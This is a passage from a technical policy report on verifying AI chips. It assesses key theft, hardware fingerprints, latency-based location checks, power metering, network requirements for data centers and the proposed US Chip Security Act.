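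A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen device key to one chip only if it checks which chip is reporting. The blockchain networks in these studies mostly checked only whether a machine was genuine, so an attacker with one stolen key could add any number of fake machines. A verifier with a register of expected chips would notice 50 machines reporting under the same identity.

### Binding GPU and host evidence

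The direct fix for a borrowed GPU report is to prove that the GPU and the host are in the same system. Checking both reports together is a first step, but it doesn't prove this, because two valid reports can come from different machines. Intel offers a single procedure for checking reports from its own processors and Nvidia's GPUs, and *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on clusters, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine.

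The GPU has to add to its signed report a value tied to its own connection, such as one derived from the key for its encrypted session with the virtual machine. The verifier could then check that the host's signed report contains the same value. Putting the host's identity in the nonce would not be enough, because a GPU elsewhere would sign that nonce too.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a related way to bind evidence for protected programs on a server. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only protected software on the same machine can derive, and a second program tries to decrypt it. If someone has relayed the request to a different machine, the two programs derive different keys and the decryption fails.

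*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a third source of evidence, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security component that records how the server started. The design ties the TPM's evidence to the report from a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to show that all the evidence comes from the same physical server. The paper proves that the design resists relays, including a "mix-and-match" attack that combines evidence from several machines, even if the host's software is malicious. However, the design is meant to show that a server is in a trusted data center, and a regulator may not trust the data center.

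None of these designs appears to have become a fix for Nvidia's GPUs in 2026. Binding would stop someone from borrowing a stranger's GPU report, but it probably wouldn't stop an operator who owned both machines and had stolen the host's key, because that operator could impersonate the host to the healthy GPU. Binding also doesn't protect against a stolen GPU key. Nvidia's fleet service attests GPUs only on machines outside confidential mode, where there may be no signed host evidence to bind.

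### Revocation after a theft

Revoking a stolen key's certificate blocks genuine reports as well as forged ones, because the verifier can't tell whether a report was signed by the chip or by someone with a copy of its key. Losing one chip's reports is tolerable, but revoking a fleet-wide key would block genuine reports from all 10,000 chips, which might tempt a manufacturer to delay revoking it.

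The main difficulty is finding out that a key has leaked, because a thief who signs plausible reports on time gives the manufacturer no reason to revoke it. Revoking the key also doesn't make earlier reports reliable. If a chip passed daily checks for 200 days before someone discovered the theft, the verifier can't rely on any report signed since it last had independent evidence that the key was safe, which may have been when the chip left the factory.

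According to the Ritual employee's review, every blockchain network that published a response either already controlled admission by other means or began to do so. Secret Network introduced a list of known, trusted nodes and suspended new ones. Chuang and colleagues likewise recommend accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. A regulator can't apply that rule to operators it distrusts, but it can refuse reports from any chip not in its register.

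### Replacing a stolen key

Replacing a stolen key helps only if the thief can't steal the new one too. *SGX.fail* describes SGX as unusual among trusted execution environments because Intel can recover from a compromise by updating the microcode and giving repaired machines new credentials. That works when the update fixes the vulnerability. After TEE.fail, a replacement key would be in the same vulnerable hardware, and an operator could steal it again in minutes.

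Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement of control over the machine. The statement includes an identifier that also appears in the machine's reports. A factory reset generates a new identifier and invalidates the old statements, so reports forged under the old identifier would no longer match a current statement. When the Ritual employee wrote the review, Intel had published the specification but had not released the tools to use it.

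This would help a cloud customer, who wants a reputable company to vouch for its own building. For tamper detection, the company that signs the statement would be the suspect, so an inspector or the manufacturer could sign instead. An industry alliance also called Proof of Cloud already uses human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine, but they have to verify processors one at a time. Rezabek et al. (2026) note that some cloud providers supply their own evidence of where a virtual machine runs, although the methods differ between providers and suit customers who have a contract with them.

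Replacing an accelerator's key would be harder. Fuses can change only once, so a chip can't get a new device identity key unless the manufacturer reserved spare fuses for it. The verifier also needs to know that the new key went to the chip. If the chip requests the new key remotely and proves its identity with the old one, the thief can make the same request. It is therefore safest to replace a key at the factory, or on site with an inspector connected directly to the chip.

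### Keys that change at every check-in

A chip could also replace its signing key routinely. At each check-in, it would generate a new key pair and sign the new public key with its current private key. The verifier would accept only signatures made with the new key at the next check-in. The new private key must be random, because a thief who had the old one could compute any key derived from it.

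Suppose a chip is due to use key 7 on Tuesday, and someone copies that key on Monday night.

| Who reports from Tuesday | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Only the original chip | Keys 7, 8 and 9 in order; the copy of key 7 is useless after Tuesday's check-in |
| Both the original and the copy | Two different reports signed with key 7, so someone must have copied it |
| Only the copy | Keys 7, 8 and 9 in order, exactly as from a healthy chip |

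In the second case, the verifier learns that a copy exists but not which report came from the chip. A healthy chip could also use key 7 twice if a confirmation is lost, so the verifier should ignore an exact repeat of Tuesday's report and raise an alarm only if the contents differ.

The first two cases help mainly against an outsider who steals a key while the chip's owner keeps reporting honestly. An operator who steals a key from its own chip can bring about the third case by blocking the original chip's reports. The copy then generates every new key, and the verifier receives an unbroken series of reports from a program instead of the chip. The original chip still holds key 7, so if an inspector connected to it directly when the verifier expected key 40, the mismatch would expose the substitution, unless the operator had found a way to load the current key back into the chip.

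Changing keys would be more effective if a missed check-in also cancelled the current key, as a device in Kohnhäuser's SCAPI drops out of the network when it misses an update. If a theft takes ten hours and keys change every hour, the copied key expires before the thief can use it, but a 15-minute theft could finish between check-ins. A cancelled chip could not rejoin by showing its permanent device identity key, because the thief might have copied that too, so it would need an inspection or some other proof of identity. With 10,000 chips, hourly check-ins and a 0.1% chance of an innocent miss at each one, about 240 chips a day would be cancelled. To reduce that number, the verifier could allow a few retries within the hour, as long as the last one came before the fastest thief could finish.

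## Checks that do not rest on the stored key

If someone may have copied a chip's key, a verifier could measure physical traits of the chip that are hard to copy, instead of relying on its signature. The verifier could also time the chip's replies, give the chip work to do, or meter the electricity used by the building that houses it.

### Hardware fingerprints

Chips of the same model differ slightly because no factory makes them perfectly alike. A hardware fingerprint is a measurable pattern in these differences that distinguishes one chip from another. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), the pattern has to vary enough between chips to identify each one, and stay stable over time and in changing conditions.

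A fingerprint check has four steps:

1. **Registration.** Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer or verifier runs a measuring program on it with many different seeds, which are numbers that change what the program measures. The verifier stores the results.
2. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier sends the chip one of those seeds, which it has never sent before.
3. **Response.** The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the new measurement.
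4. **Match.** The verifier accepts the response if it is close enough to the stored one.

The fresh seed serves as a nonce, since an old response won't match it. The response can't match the stored fingerprint exactly because the measurements are noisy. If the fingerprint begins 12, 47, 80 and the response begins 13, 45, 80, the differences add up to a distance of 3. A low threshold for this distance will reject some genuine chips, but a high one will accept some impostors.

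The scheme still depends on a secret, but the verifier, not the chip, holds it. Anyone who stole the verifier's stored seeds and responses could impersonate the chip.

### A test on 24 GPUs

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) builds a fingerprint from the order in which a GPU's small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), reach a shared counter. An H200 has 132 SMs. In each round, a thread on each SM reads the counter and increases it by one, so the number it reads shows that SM's place in the order, which differs from chip to chip. The seed determines which thread on each SM takes part and how long it waits. The numbers from all the rounds make up the fingerprint.

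They rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and two as later responses, then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each response.

| Response used | Matched to the right chip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
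| The better of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

These results are good evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart, but the test was easier than a verifier's job. A search for the closest match always picks some registered chip, even if an ordinary computer made up the response. A verifier needs a similarity threshold to reject impostors, and Tee and Happel did not test one. Runs from the same chip were usually similar but occasionally varied a lot, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips.

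Registration could also be slow. To provide a new seed every day for five years, with eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run each chip for nearly 12 hours before selling it.

Tee and Happel leave the effects of temperature, aging, transport and restarts to future work. Some drift seems likely, as *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that temperature, supply voltage and aging can all change fingerprints from FPGAs. A manufacturer could register each chip at several temperatures, but this would multiply the registration time. Aging is harder to handle because registration happens when the chip is new. Updating the record as the chip ages could let an impostor shift it gradually, as with a temperature baseline.

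They did not test imitation either. An operator can't realistically prepare every answer in advance, because one chip would need nearly 400 years to run all 4.3 billion or so possible 32-bit seeds. However, the operator could collect almost 30,000 responses a day from its own chip and try to train a program to predict the rest. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to imitate this fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest developing many measuring programs and keeping some unseen, so that an operator who had learned to imitate one would still risk failing the next.

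Happel works for TamperSec, a tamper-protection company that may benefit if governments decide stored keys are unsafe. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a similar check for people who rent GPUs. The adversary is the cloud provider or reseller, which might supply a different chip from the one it advertised, move a job to another machine, lie about the location or replay evidence from elsewhere. The customer can run ordinary programs on the GPU but can't read its serial number, firmware state or signed reports.

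The customer's program measures how long each SM takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. The delays depend on the chip's internal wiring, so they can be used to map its layout, or topology. The program then hashes a summary of the map, the program's code and settings, and evidence about the network location into a small certificate. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

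They tested five rented GPUs. An RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, and the typical variation in its map was only 0.09 clock cycles. The method also recognized types of chip:

| GPU | Layout found | Extra delay between halves |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One memory domain | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 SMs | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two pieces of silicon with 74 SMs each | 30 cycles |

A provider would therefore struggle to pass off a V100 as a B200. The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. The method distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of SMs. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model differ, and the test on 24 H200s is more direct evidence.

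A hostile host could also undermine the check. The map has no seed, so an operator who saved it once could probably send it again after moving the chip. Alpay and Alpay recommend the certificate for cooperative hosts and acknowledge that it doesn't prove the firmware is intact. The certificate seems better suited to catching a careless reseller than an operator who is hiding tampering.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its replies

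A landmark server is a trusted server at a known location that times a chip's replies to limit how far away it can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

*D* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometers.

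A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from within about 1,000 km of the server. If computing the reply or network delays took up some of that time, the chip is closer than that. With several landmark servers, each reply time gives a circle around one server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make a signal travel through fiber to a chip 3,000 km away and back in less than 30 milliseconds. A private fiber line can avoid the usual delays of the internet, but this limit still applies. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that speed and conclude only that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km. IAPS warns that honest operators' chips might then often fail to prove their location, perhaps more than half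 the time.

Slow replies are ambiguous because congestion and indirect routes also cause them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that an unusually wide range of possible locations could itself be a warning sign. IAPS proposes a simpler rule that sets a time limit for replies. If a reply takes longer, the verifier can't rule out that the chip is in a forbidden location.

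In practice, the method can be fairly precise. Alpay and Alpay placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center, using 168 probes from a public measurement network. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 79 km from it. They discarded a 169th probe that reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has already been built for the H100. It also notes that the method can't detect diversion during shipping, when the chips are off.

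The verifier has to trust whoever runs the landmark servers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Answering from the right place with a stolen key

The delay shows only that something nearby answered, so the verifier also needs to know what answered. Suppose an operator registers a chip in Singapore, copies its key to an ordinary computer there and moves the chip to a forbidden site 3,000 km away. When a nearby landmark server sends a nonce, the computer signs it with the copied key and replies in 2 milliseconds. The verifier wrongly concludes that the chip is within 200 km of the server.

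A fingerprint would make this harder. Unless the computer in Singapore can imitate the chip, it has to forward the seed to the real chip and wait for the answer, which adds at least 30 milliseconds. A different GPU in Singapore would not help, because its fingerprint would not match.

However, the verifier would have to notice those 30 milliseconds in a response that takes about 2,900. The operator could hide this difference of roughly 1% by running the chip 1% faster than normal. Tee and Happel recognize this problem but do not report how much the run time varies. A shorter program would help. If it took 29 milliseconds, a 1% speedup would save only 0.29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 29 km.

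Alpay and Alpay argue that their certificate also defeats this kind of forwarding, because a substitute chip would have the wrong map. But for the B200, the probes timed a connection to the host, not the GPU's response, so a proxy could have answered the probes while a GPU elsewhere produced the map. To rule this out, the verifier would need to time the fingerprint response.

### Timed computing challenges

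A verifier can also give a GPU a task that only a powerful chip with enough free capacity could finish in time. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of task on GPUs in their work on timing telemetry:

- searching for an input whose hash meets a target, which uses many parts of the chip at once
- a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra chips can't shorten it
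- multiplying large random matrices, which uses the circuits that do most of the work in AI models
- hashing data that should already be in the GPU's memory.

The memory test filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, a challenger asked for a hash that required reading the data in a random order. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host's memory. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the random data out of the GPU's memory, which made the delay visible. The test barely affected power use or speed, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory. The tasks that ran continuously used less memory but took computing time away from the customer's work.

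These tests don't require a secret key or trustworthy firmware. The verifier only has to trust its own clock and its own calculation of the right answer. A correct answer that arrives on time shows that a suitable GPU had the necessary capacity at that moment. It doesn't show which GPU answered, because another of the same model could have given the same answer just as quickly.

An operator could therefore keep one idle GPU to answer for many busy ones. Challenging all 10,000 chips on a site at once would make this much harder, since the operator would need about 10,000 free GPUs. It would also expose non-working replicas, because the verifier would in effect be counting working chips. But Monfared and colleagues did not measure false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often an honest operator would fail the challenge because its chips were busy.

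### Comparing reported use with power

Chips use more electricity when they work harder, so a verifier can check the operator's usage reports against power meter readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) measured how much power H100s draw during training, fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model), then used those measurements to model the power demand of a whole data center. A verifier could use a similar model to calculate how much power the reported work should need.

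Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each draw 1,000 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle. If the operator reports that 4,000 were busy all month, the chips should have averaged 4.6 megawatts. If the meter shows an average of 7.3 megawatts, about 3,000 more chips were probably busy. But one chip doing secret work would add only 0.9 kilowatts, or about 0.02%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

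Meters closer to the chips can reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests metering the power supply to each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of the work the operator had declared, which was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained prohibited training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

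At that rate, 100,000 chips would cause about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a large fleet would need a stricter rule. The result also comes from one GPU running a small model. The verifier has to make its reference recordings on the operator's own hardware, and Kimpson found that an operator who secretly ran training during the recording could blind the detector without causing any alarms. Testing the detector on known training exposed some but not all of these failures.

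A meter for the whole building would be easier to install and guard. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that found at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator could disguise the rhythm, but in small-scale training the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation. All the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector.

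These meters work without the chip's key, but someone other than the operator must control them. A meter that sends signed readings also has its own key, which must be protected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that power monitoring requires the electricity company's cooperation, which may be hard to get in a hostile country.

### Comparing reported use with network traffic

Traffic leaving the site is weaker evidence. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data center, as *How to Catch a GPU* explains, so an outside observer sees only occasional transfers such as downloads of data. An operator can disguise or avoid these. A mismatch between outgoing traffic and reported use could still be useful. If an operator reports that its chips serve millions of users but the site sends out very little data, the operator should have to explain the difference. The verifier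 would need to measure the traffic itself or get records from a network company it trusts, because the operator could falsify its own records.

### Which checks survive

In this table, a check "survives" if it still gives a correct result about what it measures, and "fails" if the operator can make it give a false one. A check is "blind" if it can't detect the change.

| Check | Key theft | Relay | Relocation | Altered firmware |
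|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fingerprint | Survives unless someone can imitate the chip | Survives | Blind without timing | Blind |
| Topology certificate | Survives if the host is cooperative | Survives for a different model; untested for the same model | Gives a rough location if the host is cooperative | Blind |
| Reply delay with a key | Fails | Survives if the verifier asks for a particular chip | Survives if the key is safe | Blind |
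| Reply delay with a fingerprint | Survives unless someone can imitate the chip | Survives | Survives if the run time is steady enough | Blind |
| Timed computing challenge | Survives | Fails if the other chip is the same model | Mostly blind | Blind, unless the firmware affects speed or memory |
| Power comparison | Survives if the meter is secure | Survives | Detects the loss of many chips but not one | Blind, unless power use changes |
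| Traffic comparison | Survives, but the evidence is weak | Survives, but the evidence is weak | Mostly blind | Mostly blind |

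## What network access data centers need

Most of these checks need a connection between the chip and a verifier outside the building. A signed report is still useful if it arrives a few minutes late, but a location check loses precision with every extra millisecond of delay.

### Traffic from 100,000 chips

For attestation, the host fetches a nonce and sends back the chip's signed report, once a day or every five minutes. Telemetry sends data out continuously. Location timing requires an immediate reply to each message from a landmark server. Licenses only need to be delivered occasionally, and staff can do this by hand.

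Nvidia doesn't publish the size of a typical attestation message, but its software reserves space for each part. Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* reserves 8,192 bytes for the report and 32 for the nonce, and *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate* reserves 5,120 for the attestation certificate chain. The total is 13,344 bytes, though real messages may be smaller. Web services often send such data as text, which adds a third, so 20 kilobytes per report is a reasonable estimate that includes some network overhead.

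The other sizes are assumptions. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists about 50 recurring readings per GPU, which come to 10 kilobytes a minute at 200 bytes each. We also assume that a license renewal takes 21 kilobytes every 30 days, and that each chip exchanges ten 1-kilobyte messages a day with each of five landmark servers.

| Function | Delay it can tolerate | Traffic per day | Average rate (megabits per second) |
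|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation once a day | Minutes, until the nonce expires | 2 gigabytes | 0.2 |
| Attestation every 5 minutes | Minutes, until the nonce expires | 576 gigabytes | 53 |
| Telemetry every minute | Minutes | 1,440 gigabytes | 133 |
| Location timing | Almost none | 5 gigabytes | 0.5 |
| License renewal | Days | 0.07 gigabytes | 0.01 |

The volume of data is not a serious constraint. If the chips attest every five minutes, all the traffic together averages less than 190 megabits per second, which is under 2% of a single 10-gigabit link. The chips would normally be spread over many sites, so each site would carry only part of that traffic. Even if the telemetry readings were five times as large, the total would be about 7% of the link.

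Availability is a bigger problem. The link in the earlier outage example was down for nearly nine hours a year. Adding a second link of the same quality would cut that to about 30 seconds, but only if the two links never failed for the same reason. Two cables in the same trench often fail together. Attestation also depends on Nvidia's three online services. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, there would be about 26 hours a year when at least one was down.

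### Firewalls and proxies

NVIDIA tells its cloud partners to provide no public internet access by default and to filter all traffic. For a confidential virtual machine, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* permits outgoing connections to a few named services and otherwise specifies "broad internet denied".

Remote reporting can work within these rules because the host opens the connection and receives the nonce as a reply. Nobody outside needs permission to connect to the data center. The connection test in Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* uses a single Nvidia address, so an operator may need only one or a few new firewall rules.

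A proxy can forward signed reports without weakening them. But even an honest proxy adds delay to timing-based location checks, and the verifier may locate the proxy instead of the chips, as in the earlier Malaysian example.

As NVIDIA warns, firewalls may also block ping, the usual tool for measuring delay. A landmark server could instead time a message over an ordinary encrypted web connection. It should start timing only after the connection is open, because opening one typically takes two extra round trips. If each round trip takes 5 milliseconds, including those two would widen the distance limit from 500 km to 1,500 km.

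### Where landmark servers must stand

A landmark server has to be close enough to the data center that its distance limit excludes every forbidden location. Let *d* be the straight-line distance between them in kilometers, *r* the length of the cable route divided by *d*, and *q* the extra delay in milliseconds from congestion and processing. The round trip takes *t* = 2*rd*/200 + *q*, so the limit is

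*D* = 100*t* = *rd* + 100*q*.

Suppose a data center is 1,500 km from the nearest forbidden country, the cable route is usually twice the straight-line distance, and the extra delay is 1 millisecond.

| Position of the landmark server | Limit *D* | Distance from server to forbidden country | Can it rule that country out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km from the data center | 140 km | At least 1,480 km | Yes |
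| 500 km away, on the side farther from the border | 1,100 km | 2,000 km | Yes |
| 500 km away, toward the border | 1,100 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 km away, but traffic goes through a hub 1,000 km off | 2,100 km | At least 1,480 km | No |

Each extra millisecond of congestion adds 100 km to the limit, so 15 milliseconds would make even the server in the first row fail. The verifier can reduce this problem by measuring many times and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion never makes a reply faster. Repetition doesn't help with an indirect route, which is slow every time. The better remedy is to connect the landmark server to the same local internet exchange as the data center, or to run a direct cable between them.

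Delay measurements leave little margin for error when a data center is near a border. If the data center were 150 km from the forbidden country, a server 20 km from the data center could be just 130 km from that country, so a limit of 140 km might not rule it out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay as a first check, then following up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection. The landmark servers must also be in buildings that the data center's operator doesn't control, because the operator could otherwise falsify the times.

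### Verifiers inside the data center

A verifier could put its own equipment on the site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and using a separate data center, which both sides have checked, to run computations without revealing private data. It estimates that this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

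An on-site verifier could challenge every chip over the local network, even during an internet outage. It could then send out a summary. At one bit per chip, for pass or fail, a summary for 100,000 chips would take 12.5 kilobytes. Sending one every five minutes would take 3.6 megabytes a day instead of 576 gigabytes. For telemetry, an on-site collector might need little new software, because NVIDIA's agent can already send its data to any service that accepts a common open format.

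An on-site verifier could also serve as a very close landmark server. Outside servers would then have to locate only the verifier, which could have hardware designed to reply quickly and predictably. But the operator controls the building, so the verifier would need its own tamper protection. An operator who stole its key could forge the results for every chip it checks.

### Isolated and classified sites

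Some data centers have no outside connection, so checking a GPU there requires local copies of the reference values and certificate statuses. Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about whether its ordinary local verifier can work offline. *Integration Options* says the verifier has no network dependencies after setup, while *Attestation using Local Verifier* says it uses Nvidia's online services for both kinds of data. The second account seems right for the default configuration, since the check can fail on an isolated machine when its request for a certificate's status times out.

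A separate product, Trust Outpost, stores both kinds of data on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for isolated systems, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

Stored data can go out of date. Nvidia's service for downloading reference values doesn't specify how long a copy remains usable, so the client has to decide, according to the IETF. Old certificate statuses are more dangerous. If staff import new data on the first of each month and Nvidia revokes a stolen key on the second, reports forged with that key could keep passing for about four weeks. Clients usually protect against an old "good" answer by including a fresh nonce in the request, but an isolated site can't send the request.

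Carrying this kind of data by hand is already a documented procedure for server processors. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes how staff write a file describing the certificates an isolated host needs, fetch the certificates on a connected computer and copy them back.

The data center also has to send the results outside the site, because the fleet agent's offline files are weak evidence that the operator can edit. Since version 1.5, Nvidia's service has offered inventory reports signed by Nvidia, but these don't help an isolated site because Nvidia can sign only a record of what reached its servers.

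A report signed by the chip is safe to carry on a disk, but the inspector also needs to know when the chip signed it. If an inspector leaves 30 nonces for June, the operator could have a chip sign all 30 on 1 June, then take it to a laboratory for the rest of the month. Broadcasting a new random nonce each day would prevent signing in advance, and the site could receive the nonces through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. However, the chip could still sign late. If an inspector collects the reports on 30 June, the chip could have signed the one for 3 June on any day since then, so it could be away for weeks and sign the missed reports when it returned.

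An outward diode lets reports leave promptly but blocks incoming nonces, so the verifier needs some other proof that the reports are fresh, such as a timestamp from a clock in the chip that the operator can't change. Using one diode in each direction would let nonces in and reports out, but it would also give a classified site the two-way connection it was trying to avoid. Restricting both links to short messages of fixed length would reduce that risk. Checking location by timing requires a round trip, so it can't be done with a single diode.

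### A token that makes the challenge

A verifier can also send a small trusted computer, called a token, to challenge a machine behind a diode. One design does this for a server that processes confidential data in a sealed room. The diode lets data in but lets nothing out until the work is finished.

1. A reviewer inspects the room and certifies the key of the server's TPM, the component that records how the server started.
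2. The verifier loads a checking program onto the token, arranges shared secrets with it, and carries it to the site or ships it in a tamper-evident envelope.
3. Staff connect the token to the server. The verifier sends a nonce through the diode, and the server passes it to the token.
4. The token challenges the TPM and checks its signed measurements.
5. The token signs and encrypts a transcript of the exchange, then sends it out through a separate one-way channel, such as the server room's camera feed.
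6. The verifier checks the transcript and its nonce. Only then does it release its share of the key that unlocks the confidential data.

The electronic exchange should be quick, but delivering the token could take days. That delay is acceptable before one confidential job but far too long for a daily check-in. The token could presumably stay connected and repeat the check, but someone would have to guard it. This design's token has two known flaws that let an attacker with unsupervised physical access take control of it.

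The verifier has to trust the reviewer's inspection and, to some extent, the staff who handle the token. It doesn't have to trust the token itself completely, because a hijacked token couldn't forge the evidence in the transcript that the TPM signs in response to the verifier's own nonce.

Tamper detection is harder because the staff work for the suspect. They could connect the token to a different server that the reviewer had also certified, unless the token accepted only one particular TPM. The camera may not reveal the swap. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can stage remote video inspections or use AI to generate a false feed. The TPM also reports only on the server's software, not its accelerators, so the token would have to collect a signed report from each GPU.

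### What a permanent channel exposes

An operator may not want a permanent reporting channel, even if it trusts the verifier's government. NVIDIA's agent sends each machine's name, its private and public internet addresses, and its GPUs' serial numbers. It also reports how busy the matrix-multiplication circuits are and how much data passes between GPUs. Someone with these records could count a company's chips and guess when its next model had finished training, for example by seeing 8,000 chips work in step for six weeks. Encryption hides the contents of the reports in transit, but an observer may still be able to estimate the size of the fleet from the number and timing of connections.

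Attestation alone reveals less, but still reveals some information. Under the terms for a research version of its attestation services, NVIDIA collects the customer's internet address and information about the GPU's identity.

The collection service would be an attractive target because it holds records from many companies. Since version 1.1, Nvidia's service has compared customers' machines with a database of known security flaws, so an intruder might get a list of machines that still need security fixes. An intruder who could change the results could also make a tampered chip pass, or raise false alarms about thousands of healthy ones. Customers who follow Nvidia's instructions run the agent with administrator rights, so a malicious update could do serious damage on the host even though the service has no command for controlling GPUs.

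A data center that relies on one verifier also risks losing access to it. NVIDIA announced in *What can I help you with?* that its three attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. A company that issues such keys can withdraw them, much as a license issuer can refuse renewals.

### Limiting the exposure

Detecting altered firmware requires the chip's identity, a nonce, the measurements and a signature. It doesn't require host names or a minute-by-minute record of activity, but without that data the verifier can't look for unusual power use or temperatures. An on-site verifier could examine the data and send out only alarms, in messages of the same length at the same times each day, so that an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the workload.

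Allowing only outgoing connections keeps outsiders from starting one, but replies still come in, and an attacker might exploit a flaw in the agent to take over the host with a malicious reply. A diode that only lets data out removes that risk, but it also blocks the nonce, the one-time number used to check that a report is fresh. For most commercial sites, allowing outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses seems a reasonable compromise.

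Using several verifiers reduces the dependence on any one of them. Three verifiers could each supply a random number, and the chip could sign a single report containing *n* = Hash(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃). The report would be fresh as long as at least one of the three numbers was unpredictable. If a verdict needed two votes, one compromised verifier could not clear or fail a chip on its own. However, all three would still get their reference values and certificates from Nvidia. Fleet data could also leak from any of them, so the case for several verifiers is stronger when reports contain minimal data.

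### Outages made by the operator

Even with these measures, an operator can cause an outage to hide an attack, for instance by adding a firewall rule or letting a proxy's certificate expire. When an agent can't connect, NVIDIA recommends checking the firewall rules and network configuration, but an outside observer can't tell whether an error in either was deliberate.

Blocking only some of the traffic is riskier for the operator. Since version 1.3, Nvidia's agent has sent heartbeats separately from telemetry, so if heartbeats continue while signed reports stop, the verifier can rule out a general network failure. A careful operator would therefore cut off the whole site. This is expensive for a cloud company whose customers need access, and the verifier could also test from outside whether the site's public services still responded. A private training cluster may have no public services,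 so its operator could disconnect it for ten hours and lose little.

The verifier could supply a second connection, such as a satellite terminal attached to its on-site equipment. The operator could disable this too, but would then have to explain two simultaneous failures. If the operator doesn't own the cable, the network company's records could help confirm or disprove a claimed cable fault.

Repeated outages can also suggest tampering. If honest sites average one outage a year and outages are independent, a site should have six or more in a year only about once in 1,700 years. A contract could require an inspection after a certain number of outages or hours offline, whatever the operator's explanation, though one short attack could still stay under the limit.

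## Objections from industry and foreign governments

Operators may not want to send the reports even if their networks could easily carry them, and chipmakers may not want to make their customers do so. Since 2025, most of the public objections have been responses to one American bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Although the bill is about location rather than altered firmware, most of the objections also apply to tamper detection, because remote location checks need the same signed reports and connection to a verifier.

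### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching one in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

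On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the Act in the final defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland, a reporter for Bloomberg, that the text had changed very little. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defense bill, so the Act was not yet law.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the full text as it stood on 28 June, and the final version may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips sent abroad. Four kinds qualify:

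- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
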